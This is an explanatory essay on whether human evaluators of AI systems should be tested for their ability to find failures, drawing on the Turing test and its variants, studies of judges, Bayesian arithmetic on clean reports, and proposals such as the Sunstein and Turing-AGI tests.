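# Certifying human evaluators on their ability to find failures in AI systems

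## The imitation game and the proposal to examine its judge

An evaluator of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person whose task is to find failures in an AI system. A failure is behaviour that breaks a stated requirement and that other people can confirm once it is pointed out. For example, a chatbot fails if it gives the wrong dose of a drug, but a tone that annoys one tester is a failure only if it breaks a written requirement about tone.

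Most testing of AI examines the system and takes the evaluator's ability for granted. Under certification, a certifying body would first give the evaluator a test to which the body already had the answers, then formally find that the evaluator had shown a defined competence. No single paper founded the idea. It draws on practical worries about testing and on a much older argument about who should judge a machine, which usually starts with Alan Turing's imitation game.

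A dispute from early 2026 shows the practical worry. ChatGPT Health is a consumer chatbot that gives health guidance, including advice about how urgently to seek care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it within weeks of its January launch. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) called this the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions, the team put each one to the chatbot under 16 conditions, and three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was. According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), the chatbot handled moderately urgent cases well, but it rated 65% of the non-urgent cases as too urgent and 52% of the emergencies as not urgent enough.

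A second group of researchers repeated part of the evaluation. They agreed that health chatbots need rigorous independent testing, but concluded that the headline rate for emergencies depended heavily on the test's format and should not be treated as a stable estimate of how the chatbot behaves in ordinary use.

The same dispute could arise between two evaluators whom a hospital hires to examine the same chatbot for a week. One reports that the chatbot plays down emergencies, and the other reports no faults. The hospital cannot tell from the reports whether the first evaluator is perceptive or alarmist, or whether the second is careful or missed something. It could find out by giving both evaluators a set of chatbot answers for which it holds an answer key, a record of which answers contain failures.

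Suppose the set has 100 answers, 20 of which contain failures. The first evaluator reports 18 of the 20 failures, but also reports 16 of the 80 sound answers. The second reports 6 of the 20 failures and none of the sound answers. Reporting a failure is a hit, passing over one is a miss, and reporting a sound answer as a failure is a false alarm. The first evaluator therefore has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the second has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of zero. Results like these would change how the hospital reads the original reports. It would treat a clean report from the second evaluator, who misses 14 failures in 20, as weak evidence that the chatbot is sound, and it would need to double-check any failure reported by the first, who flags one sound answer in five.

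That exercise covers only spotting, which means recognising a failure in output that the evaluator already has. Many failures appear only in response to certain inputs. Probing means choosing inputs or lines of inquiry that expose such failures, and red teaming is organised probing in which people try to make a system misbehave. An examiner can test probing with planted failures, which are faults the examiner deliberately puts into a system to see whether the evaluator finds them. The dispute over ChatGPT Health was largely about probing, since the two groups disagreed about which inputs would fairly test how the chatbot treats emergencies.

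### Turing's rules

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question of whether machines can think. He thought that trying to answer it from the common use of the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game.

The game is first played by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, and the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Both type their replies, ideally over a teleprinter link between the rooms, so that their voices don't give them away. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part.

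The text link keeps the players' voices, appearance and physical abilities out of the contest, so the interrogator must judge them by conversation, which can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a long addition and a chess problem. The players may boast of their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot demand that they demonstrate either.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He did not require the interrogator to pass a test of competence.

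Many later readers mistook Turing's prediction for the rules of his test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that the length of the conversation, the number of exchanges and the percentage are all adjustable, and that Turing fixed them only for his prediction. Proudfoot (2024), in another encyclopedia article titled *The Turing Test*, describes three rival ways of scoring. In the first, the machine passes if interrogators identify it no more than 70% of the time. In the second, it must do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. In the third, which uses Turing's own comparison, it passes if interrogators are wrong as often with the machine as they are with the man and the woman.

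The choice of score matters a lot. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to excuse odd replies. *The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2022) prints a conversation in which the chatbot offers greetings from its guinea pig and then declines to discuss the weather. The judge took it for a human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the contest was also too small to support a claim about what an average interrogator would do.

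Later systems have a stronger claim to have passed Turing's test. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) cites an experiment in which people talking to one partner at a time did no better than chance at deciding whether GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, was a human or a machine. Proudfoot held in 2024 that no reported test had yet followed Turing's specifications.

A pass was supposed to count as evidence of thought. Proudfoot reads Turing as saying that doing well in the game is sufficient for thinking, in the everyday sense of the word, but not necessary, so a machine that does badly may still think. Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could in fact play the game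 well.

In 1952 Turing described another version, in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player that may be a human or a machine. He noticed that jurors might say "machine" every time, without proper thought, to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Such a juror would score a hit on every machine but a false alarm on every human, so a judge cannot be graded on hits alone.

### Variants that move the judge

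Several later authors examined the judge's role more closely, and Watt came closest to treating the judge as a problem. His *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996) starts from what he called naive psychology, the evolved faculty that people use to predict and understand one another. This faculty biases the judge in Turing's game because people tend to ascribe mental states to almost anything, sometimes with little regard to how it behaves.

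Watt responded by proposing an inverted test, in which a system does the judging. In the 1996 wording, the system passes if it cannot distinguish between two humans, or between a human and a machine that would pass the normal Turing test, but can distinguish between a human and a machine that a human observer would recognize as a machine. In his doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people*, Watt (1998) summarizes the requirement as powers of discrimination equivalent to a human's.

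Under this rule, a system would fail if it correctly identified machines that human judges mistake for people. The standard is human judgement, including its errors, and nobody checks it against anything else. That suited Watt's purpose, which was to find out whether a machine attributes minds as people do. He did not offer the test as a serious replacement for Turing's. He also conceded that a programmer could trivially fake an inability to discriminate, though he thought the ability to discriminate would be very hard to fake.

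Walsh doubted that last point. A program could ask every partner a stock question, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy will not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Any partner who answers wrong is probably a machine. This method requires no understanding of minds, and it works as long as the other machines are bad at such questions.

In Walsh's own proposal, the meta-Turing test, every participant judges every other. Humans and machines converse in pairs, and after each conversation both sides say whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A machine passes if the humans consistently take it for a human and it reliably identifies the machines that the humans recognise as machines. Walsh exempted it from recognising machines that also fool the humans. Without that exemption, a program that passed one year could fail the next merely because someone had entered a better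 rival.

An organiser of such a contest would have a record of every human's verdicts and could work out how accurate each person had been. Walsh did not use this record. Only machines can pass his test, and he set no pass mark for the people. He worried about human error, but responded by making the test easier for the machine. He first asked that no judge should recognise the machine in a one-to-one test, then suggested that it should have to fool only 90% of the judges, because people had scored only 92% on questions like the one about the trophy.

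The name "reverse Turing test" covers two further arrangements. In one, a person tries to convince a human judge that he or she is a computer. Doing this well takes some knowledge of how computers go wrong, which is closer to an evaluator's skill than anything in Turing's own game, but the judge still decides only whether the player is a person or a computer. In the other, a computer decides whether a user is a person, as in the CAPTCHAs used on websites. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives the full name as "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Passing a CAPTCHA shows that a user is probably human, but not what they are good at.

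Rathi and colleagues added one more change, the displaced test, in which a person reads the transcript of an interrogation that somebody else conducted and then gives a verdict. The judge is whoever gives the verdict, and an interrogator is a judge who also asks the questions. This distinction resembles the one between spotting and probing, since someone reading a transcript has only the answers already given, while an interrogator can follow up a suspicious one. Rathi, Bergen and Jones remark that the Turing test also evaluates its judge, though neither of their experiments sets a standard that a judge must reach.

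### Detecting identity and detecting failure

One of Turing's sample exchanges shows how much an evaluator's task differs from an interrogator's. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. An interrogator who notices the error has some reason to think a person made it, since, as Turing says elsewhere in the paper, slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would quickly give away a man pretending to be a machine. The error therefore helps the machine in the imitation game, but an evaluator who notices it has found a failure.

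Conversely, a medical chatbot may give flawless advice in a style no human doctor would use. The interrogator would recognize it as a machine at once, but the evaluator would have no failure to report.

| | Imitation game | Examination of an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who is examined | The machine | The human evaluator |
| What must be detected | Identity: which player is the machine | Failure: which behaviour breaks a stated requirement |
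| Who holds the answer key | The organiser, who knows which player is which | The examiner, who planted the failures or had experts confirm them |
| What counts as a pass | Interrogators go wrong often enough; how often is in dispute | The evaluator reaches a set hit rate and stays under a set false-alarm rate |
| How skilled the judge must be | As skilled as an "average interrogator" | Skilled enough for a defined task, which is the thing under test |
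| What a poor result implies | Interrogators can tell this machine from a person; it may still think | The evaluator has not shown the competence, so a clean report from them carries little weight |

In practice, the imitation game and an exam for evaluators differ most in where the answer key comes from. The organiser of an imitation game already has one, because somebody connected the machine and knows which line leads to it. An examiner of evaluators has to build one, and may build it badly. A system with five planted failures can easily contain a sixth that nobody knew about. An evaluator who reports the sixth will appear to have raised a false alarm until someone checks, and a careless examiner might mark down the best candidate for it.

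The required skill also depends on the system. Almost any adult can hold a conversation and guess who they are talking to. But an evaluator needs some medical knowledge to notice that a chatbot has underestimated a medical emergency, and that knowledge won't help much in evaluating a program that writes software. So a certificate would have to name the kind of system and the kind of failure its holder had shown skill with. It would also have to state whether the examination covered spotting, probing or both.

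Certification applies to individuals, while accreditation is a finding that an organisation is fit to test systems or certify people. Some people who distrust untested judges would rather start with accreditation. There are roughly four views on what to do about human judges. Some people would keep judges ordinary, arguing that an AI system has to work for ordinary people and that hand-picked experts would give the wrong answer about whether it does. Others would examine judges, because a report of "no failures" means little until its author has shown that they can find some. A third group would replace human judges with machines, which can read far more output at a lower cost. A fourth would license organisations, arguing that a sound evaluation depends on access, method and independence, which no individual evaluator controls.

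## The case for ordinary, untested judges

Turing asked for ordinary judges. In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a discussion broadcast on BBC radio in January 1952, he described a version of his game with a jury whose members "should not be expert about machines". Each jury had to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes facing a real man instead of a machine, and a machine passed if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

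Turing gave no reason for the rule, but his 1948 report suggests one. In it, he claimed that whether we call something intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, points out that readers almost always overlook this passage. Turing added that we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine simply because one of them had found out its rules. An expert on machines is likely to know or guess the rules, so an expert's verdict would partly reflect training.

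An expert would also know which questions expose a weak program. Walsh's question about the trophy and the suitcase can do this without any real conversation, but Turing seems to have wanted the jury to judge by conversation. He let the jury ask anything and, as IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* recounts, allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". With specialists on the jury, the test would tend to become a contest between their tricks and the machine's.

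The 1948 report also describes an early version of the game, based on chess. The judge plays against either a person or a "paper machine", which is a person following written rules as a computer would, and has to say which. Turing wanted the judge to be a "rather poor" player. A strong one might have recognised the machine from its moves. But he wanted the human opponent to be rather poor too, so he may only have wanted an even match.

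It is easy to read too much into these remarks. In HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges says Turing did not take the details of the test very seriously, though he liked the idea of ordinary people deciding "like a jury in a trial".

Proudfoot thinks the ordinary judge has a much larger role. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), she argues that, for Turing, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game played in the actual world. Intelligence would then resemble colour, which some philosophers define by how things look to normal observers in normal conditions. On this reading, an expert would be the wrong judge. The philosopher Peter Millican instead reads the 1948 passage as a warning that our judgements of intelligence are prone to prejudice. If he is right,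 the passage gives untrained people no special authority.

Even Proudfoot's reading helps only partly when the question is about failures. A wrong drug dose is wrong whoever reads it, and a pharmacist is more likely than most people to notice. But some requirements depend on the reader. If a hospital requires that patients understand a chatbot's instructions, a patient's misunderstanding is direct evidence of a failure, while a specialist finding the instructions clear is only weak evidence that patients will understand them.

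### The Canterbury experiment

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, including Proudfoot, applied Turing's rule literally in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026). They ran the three-player game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. For the game against a computer, they excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments. They also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and excluded people with expertise in psychology from it. None of the interrogators had to show any skill at identifying chatbots.

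The computer was GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to pose as a student at the university. Each interrogator sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each hidden player, and could talk for as long as they liked. They gave their verdict by labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". After exclusions, the team had 37 games of each kind, each with a different interrogator.

Thirty-six of the 37 interrogators identified the computer. Only 16 of 37 identified the man posing as a woman, which is no better than guessing. To pass by Turing's comparison, the computer would have had to fool interrogators about as often as the men did, which was more than half the time.

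Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that AI had passed the test were premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain them. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide which player was the computer, and about 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Interrogators in the best-known online version of the three-player game had five minutes for both conversations. The chatbots that did best there also had instructions to play a young, introverted person who used slang, which can make odd answers easier to excuse.

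The time limit probably explains less than the team suggests. In the Canterbury games, duration did not predict whether the interrogator was right, though this is weak evidence because people who can stop when they like will stop once they feel sure. Stronger evidence comes from a replication of the online experiment with 396 games of 15 minutes each, in which interrogators still picked out GPT-5 with a persona only 41% of the time. In the five-minute games, they had picked out GPT-4.5 24% of the time in one sample and 31% in another, so longer games may have helped, but not enough to stop the machine passing at the 50% mark. GPT-4-Turbo may have been easier to catch because it is older than both of these models and its instructions asked for formal answers of no more than two sentences.

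*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) offers a better comparison, because it reports two versions of the test with the same very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. The judges were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first version, the model was told to act like a person and chatted with each judge for two minutes, with no human for comparison. Of the 41 judges, 18 (44%) recognised it as a machine. In the second version, each judge chatted with the model and a person side by side for five minutes, and 22 of 31 judges (71%) identified the machine. The judges in the second version also took a short quiz on their instructions and could earn a bonus for a correct answer, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. But none of the changes required the judges to know more about AI.

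This is good support for the Canterbury team's main point, that a badly designed test can make ordinary judges look worse than they are. It doesn't quite justify using just anyone as a judge, because both teams checked that their judges understood the task, though neither tested their skill. The Canterbury team excluded eight games because participants had misunderstood their roles, and Rahimov and colleagues used their quiz to remove people who weren't paying attention.

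### Failures that users find

The modern case for ordinary judges depends more on who uses AI systems than on Turing. Millions of people ask chatbots things that no test team would think of, in their own words and for their own reasons. They will run into failures that a small group of similar professionals might never trigger. Researchers call it user-driven or "everyday" auditing when users notice such a failure, tell each other about it and investigate it together.

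A well-known example is the algorithm Twitter used to choose which part of a large picture to show in a preview. In September 2020 a white user noticed that the preview kept showing his face and leaving out his Black colleague's. Within days, people were testing the algorithm by posting long pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. Twitter replied that it had tested the system for bias before release and found no evidence of it. Its researchers looked again and reported in 2021 that the crops favoured white people over Black people and women over men. The company largely gave up automatic cropping.

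Nobody had picked these users for their skill, though some worked in technology. They had a much wider range of pictures than any test set, and some had a personal reason to care whose faces were left out of the previews. Their findings were also easy to check, since anyone with an account could post a picture and see its preview.

Selecting people for experience can even produce worse judges. In the two-minute chats run by Rahimov and colleagues, people who described their experience with AI as advanced did worse against the disguised model than people with intermediate experience, possibly because they were overconfident. The groups were small, and the researchers still recommend testers with experience detecting language models. But a panel of specialists who all learned the same warning signs could well miss the same things.

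The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to build ordinary use into formal testing. Its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) includes field tests, in which people use an application realistically. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki says human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time".

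NIST (2025) reported on a pilot with three kinds of chatbot. One discussed television series without giving away the plot, one planned meals around the user's diet, and one planned trips. Field testers chatted until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators read the dialogues and rated them separately. NIST's example results give a risk score from each group, on a scale where 10 is the worst:

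| Application | Field testers | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| Meal planner | 2.03 | 3.56 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 3.58 |

Each row covers a different application and task, so NIST warns against comparing rows. The two groups also answered different questions, so the gaps within a row are suggestive at best. Still, on trips and meals the people using the chatbot saw less risk than the annotators did, as one would expect if users rarely check a bus route or a list of ingredients while chatting.

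Although the television guide seems to show the reverse, its testers may have met real failures and put them down to poor service. They rated it unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, but fairly accurate, and they reported no spoilers. The annotators still recorded some violations of the application's rules. NIST counts withholding harmless information as a violation, as well as revealing a spoiler. An ordinary user can make useful complaints without being able to say which requirement the system has broken.

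The annotators' ratings were also an imperfect answer key. When asked whether a dialogue contained a violation, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times, and that they could not tell 111 times. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* makes clear that NIST did not intend to certify anyone or anything with this method. NIST is continuing with the approach, though, and in September 2026 it published a manual for planning evaluations of the same kind.

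### How unprepared judges go wrong

The obvious objection to untested judges is that ordinary people are easily fooled. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary knew it was a program, but she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. The tendency to credit a simple program with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect.

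People still mistake ELIZA, a program from 1966, for a human. Rahimov and colleagues note that in a recent three-player experiment only 76% of interrogators identified it as the machine. The rest took it for the human and the actual human for the machine. Rahimov and colleagues blame the set-up, in which people switched between questioning and answering and earned no bonus for identifying the machine correctly.

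People also mistake humans for machines. This is called the confederate effect, after the hidden humans, or confederates, in Turing-style contests. At the first Loebner Prize, the best-known of these contests, in 1991, the organisers limited each hidden player to a single topic because no program could have coped with free conversation. Cynthia Clay, a human, answered questions about Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a machine, and one explained that no human would know so much about the subject.

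Embarrassment may also have played a part. Proudfoot notes that early Loebner judges were extremely suspicious and would rather call a human a machine than be fooled by a machine, as Turing had feared his jurors would. An evaluator with the same attitude would report every odd answer as a failure, and developers would soon stop reading the reports.

The Loebner Prize contests provide some evidence that ordinary judges can tell programs from people. Conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes, and in nearly three decades no program won the silver medal, which required it to fool half the judges in the three-player game. The programs were weak by present standards, so this is weak evidence of how the same judges would do now.

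In 2014, the organisers of a Turing test could announce that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed only because they treated Turing's prediction as the pass mark. Two-thirds of the judges were not fooled. The other third readily excused the odd replies because the chatbot was posing as a teenager, which should worry anyone who relies on untrained evaluators. A person who makes similar allowances for a friendly or modest chatbot will miss real failures.

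Proudfoot argues that the three-player game corrects for such habits without training anybody. An interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will see them in both hidden players, so over enough games the tendency should affect the human and the machine equally. This is a good answer for the imitation game but less useful for finding failures. The correction depends on comparing the machine with a real person, and someone reading a chatbot's medical advice rarely has the correct advice to compare it with.

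### Pooling many judges

Another reply is that nobody needs to rely on a single ordinary judge. Suppose that each judge is right 71% of the time, as in Rahimov and colleagues' side-by-side chats, and that the judges err independently. If 11 of them vote on the same case, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. This is an instance of the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

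The theorem also implies that pooling helps only if the average judge is better than chance at the task, and makes verdicts worse if the average judge is below chance. If judges are right 44% of the time, as in the two-minute chats, a majority of 11 will be right only 34% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 11% of the time. Somebody therefore has to test whether the judges are better than chance at the task in question. The Canterbury interrogators were nearly perfect with the computer but no better than chance with the man and the woman, so a good record on one task doesn't guarantee a good record on another.

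The judges' errors must also be largely independent. Eugene Goostman's persona gave every judge the same excuse for the chatbot's mistakes, and a hundred judges who all accept it provide little more information than one. Judges who lack the same knowledge also tend to make the same errors. If 20 out of 100 failures in a medical chatbot look fine to anyone without medical training, any number of untrained readers will miss those 20.

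A study can have many judges without pooling their verdicts. Temtsin and colleagues report that about 1.5 million people played the online game "Human or Not?" and identified its chatbots 60% of the time. Having so many players makes the 60% figure very precise but no higher, because only one person judged each chatbot conversation.

Unlike voting, finding a failure may take only one person. If each user independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular failure, the chance that at least one of 50 users will notice it is about 92%. A crowd of poor evaluators can therefore discover failures that a few good ones miss, which is the best argument for user-driven auditing.

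But the same calculation applies to false alarms. If each user also has a 5% chance of objecting to any given sound answer, at least one of the 50 will object to about 92% of the sound answers. Somebody then has to separate the real failures from the false alarms. This was easy with Twitter's previews, because anyone could repeat the experiment. Judging reports about a drug dose or an urgent symptom takes someone who can tell the difference, and the users who sent in the reports cannot vouch for that person's ability.

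## The case for examining the people who judge AI

Evaluators need to be good at telling real AI failures from false alarms, and nobody else can know whether they are without checking. A report of "no failures" is weak evidence unless the evaluator usually finds the failures that exist. Anyone who relies on the report therefore needs to know first what share of existing failures the evaluator tends to find.

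Rathi, Bergen and Jones write that the merit of a Turing test depends on how well its judge can discriminate. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, interrogators took ELIZA for the human about as often as they did GPT-4o, a far more capable OpenAI model that had not been given a persona. Some of these interrogators may have been careless, but many chose ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI, which was a mistaken theory of how machines behave. An evaluator with a mistaken theory of how chatbots fail could look for failures in the wrong places and be just as confident.

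An evaluator's skill matters most when they report no failures. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, other people can check the dose, even if they have a low opinion of the evaluator. When the evaluator reports no failures, there is no specific claim like this to check. Other people can read a log of what the evaluator tried, and may find that nobody asked about children or pregnancy, but they can't tell from the log whether the evaluator would have recognised a bad answer.

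### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a certain serious failure. Out of 200 such chatbots, we would expect 100 to have it. An evaluator who finds such failures 30% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, would report 30 of the faulty chatbots and give clean reports to the other 70, along with the 100 sound ones. Since 70 of those 170 clean reports would be wrong, a clean report from this evaluator would lower the chance of a failure only from 50% to 41%.

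An evaluator with a hit rate of 90% would miss only 10 of the 100 faulty chatbots. Ten of that evaluator's 110 clean reports would be wrong, so a chatbot with a clean report would still have a 9% chance of being faulty.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the chance of a failure before the evaluation, *h* the evaluator's hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a failure remains after a clean report is

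*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With no false alarms, it gives these results:

| Evaluator's hit rate | Chance of failure was 10% | Chance of failure was 50% | Chance of failure was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 90% | 1% | 9% | 47% |

The starting chance of a failure matters as much as the evaluator does. If almost all chatbots of this kind have the failure, the chance that this one has it is still close to 50% after a clean report from a very good evaluator. The hospital usually has to guess the starting chance, and examining the evaluator won't reveal it. False alarms make less difference to a clean report. If the starting chance is 50% and the evaluator has a hit rate of 90%, a clean report leaves a 9% chance of a failure when the evaluator raises no false alarms, and 11% when the evaluator wrongly reports 20% of sound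 chatbots.

The same arithmetic shows when an examination would be worth paying for. Suppose the hospital thinks its evaluator is equally likely to be someone who finds 30% of such failures or someone who finds 90%. If the odds of a failure were even before the evaluation, a clean report leaves a 29% chance of one, as it would with an evaluator known to find 60%. An examination would change that figure to 41% if it showed the lower rate, or 9% if it showed the higher one. A hospital that will use the chatbot only if the risk is below 15% could not act on a clean report from the unexamined evaluator, but it could act on one from an evaluator who had shown the higher rate. A hospital willing to accept a 45% risk would use the chatbot after a clean report whatever the examination showed, so the examination would not change its decision.

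The hospital could instead hire more evaluators. If seven evaluators each find 30% of such failures and err independently, all seven will miss the same failure only 8% of the time, which is slightly better than one evaluator who finds 90%. But to know that seven were enough, the hospital would have to know that each finds 30% of the failures, not 10%, and that they don't share a blind spot.

Knowing evaluators' error rates can also help reconcile reports that seem to conflict. Suppose the hospital's two evaluators from the beginning each read the same 1,000 new answers from a chatbot. The first, who has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, reports 270 failures. The second, whose rates are 30% and zero, reports 30. Both reports are consistent with a failure rate of 10%, or 100 failures in the 1,000 answers. At that rate, the first evaluator should report 90 of the failures and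 180 of the 900 sound answers, for a total of 270, and the second should report 30 of the failures and none of the sound answers.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops a more careful version of this correction for cases where one AI model judges another. It uses a small set of human-labeled outputs to estimate how often the judge is right about bad outputs and wrong about good ones. The judge then labels a much larger set. The pass mark allows for both the judge's errors and the uncertainty in estimating them, so that the chance of certifying an unsafe model stays below a chosen limit. The basic arithmetic would also work for a human judge if the person's error rates stayed about the same across both sets, though tiredness and boredom could change them. The correction also gives only a rate, so the hospital would learn that about 100 answers were bad but not which ones.

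### Pseudointelligence

*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) describes the dependence on the evaluator mathematically. It borrows the idea from pseudorandomness, a concept in computer science. Whether a source counts as pseudorandom depends on who is trying to tell it from a truly random one. Suppose two people toss a coin to decide who starts a game. The toss is random enough if the person calling it can only watch the coin, but not if they have sensors that measure its motion and a computer fast enough to predict how it will land.

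Murty and colleagues say the same about claims of intelligence. Their definition has three parts:

- A capability, *μ*, is a distribution over questions and acceptable answers. It works like an ideal respondent.
- A model, *g*, is any system that takes questions and returns answers.
- An evaluator, *e*, questions a hidden respondent for a number of rounds, can choose each question in the light of earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects the respondent as the ideal one.

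The evaluator's power to tell the model from the ideal, which they call the distinction, is

dist<sub>*e*</sub>(*g*, *μ*) = |Pr[*e* accepts *g*] − Pr[*e* accepts *μ*]|.

If an evaluator accepts the ideal respondent 95% of the time and the model 40% of the time, the distinction is 0.55. An evaluator who accepts everything or rejects everything, like the juror Turing worried about who always says "machine", has a distinction of zero, however bad the model is. If rejecting a respondent counts as reporting a failure, the distinction is the hit rate on a faulty model minus the false-alarm rate on a flawless one.

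The full definition involves two learning procedures. One learns to build models and the other learns to build evaluators, each from its own samples of the capability. The model builder is pseudointelligent relative to the evaluator builder if, for every capability in a stated class, the distinction is at most a small number *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is also small.

On this view, the claim that a chatbot passed is incomplete without details of which evaluators tested it and what they were looking for. A certificate could supply some of those details.

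Murty and colleagues also argue that developers who put more resources into models should put more into evaluating them, for example by giving evaluators more examples or computing power. An evaluator that stays the same while models improve will find it harder to tell a model from the ideal, and more models will pass. If that holds for people, a certificate earned on a chatbot from 2023 is weak evidence of how well its holder would evaluate one from 2026, and certificates would need an expiry date.

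The framework's evaluators are algorithms trained on samples, and Murty and colleagues don't discuss how to measure a person. They leave for later work how many samples an evaluator needs compared with the model. They also warn that their definition cannot replace a case-by-case assessment before a model is released, because real use may not resemble anything the evaluators tried. Unlike perceived intelligence, a failure doesn't depend on who is looking, but how much anyone can conclude from not finding one depends on the evaluator.

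### Choosing skilled judges and testing them

Several people have proposed tests of AI that rely on a skilled judge, but most of them choose the judge only by reputation or occupation.

According to *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum suggested in 2003 using the imitation game to test whether a machine had reached professional quality in a field, with an expert in that field as the judge.

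Vinay Chaudhri, an AI researcher, made a similar proposal in *Nature* in 2025. In extracts in Briefly's *We need a new Turing test to assess AI's real-world knowledge*, he points out that AI models can pass the Chartered Financial Analyst exam and still do poorly on simple tasks that employers give to junior analysts. Courts have fined lawyers for filing AI-written briefs that cited nonexistent cases. Chaudhri calls this a proxy failure, meaning that the exam measures something other than the skill it is supposed to measure. An exam result is better evidence of a person's ability than of a machine's, because a lawyer with top marks probably wouldn't invent a case. Chaudhri would instead have an acclaimed legal scholar, such as Cass Sunstein of Harvard, interview the model. To pass this "Sunstein test", the model would have to handle ambiguity and contradiction.

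The Sunstein test selects its judge without testing him. Chaudhri's own argument gives reason to worry about that, because fame as a legal scholar is also a proxy. It is good evidence that someone knows the law, but much weaker evidence that they can find the questions a language model will get wrong. A scholar who has spent decades arguing with other scholars may never think to check whether a case the model cites exists.

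A reply in *Nature* objected to the Sunstein test for a different reason. The extract in Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness* accepts that an expert interview is a good way to check technical proficiency, but warns that it could let a small elite decide which AI tools people should trust. The panels of peers proposed in the title would widen the range of people who judge. That may well be good, but it also leaves open whether any of them can find failures.

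Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the judge even more to do in the Turing-AGI Test, which he proposed in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). Ng defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In his test, the judge designs several days of work for a candidate, which is either a computer or a skilled professional. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

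Ng wants the judge to have this freedom because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set published in advance. He has a point, but the freedom also makes the result depend heavily on the judge. One judge might give the candidate a week of routine calls, and another might include a caller who lies about who they are. The same computer could pass with the first judge and fail with the second. Comparing it with a professional helps only if the work is hard enough to show a difference between them. Ng doesn't say how to choose or test the judge. He complains that simulated typing errors fooled judges in the Loebner Prize contests, but his remedy is to change the task.

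Another proposal, "The next Turing tests", appeared in *Science* in August 2026. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, José Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors want to stop asking whether an AI can imitate or replace a person. They would ask whether it has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether its use is good for society overall. The summary gives these criteria for AI systems and their uses, but none for the people who apply them. It would be very hard to examine evaluators on some of the criteria. An examiner can test whether they notice a wrong dose by planting one in a set of answers, but can't easily build a similar test for a gradual loss of skill among people who have used a chatbot for five years.

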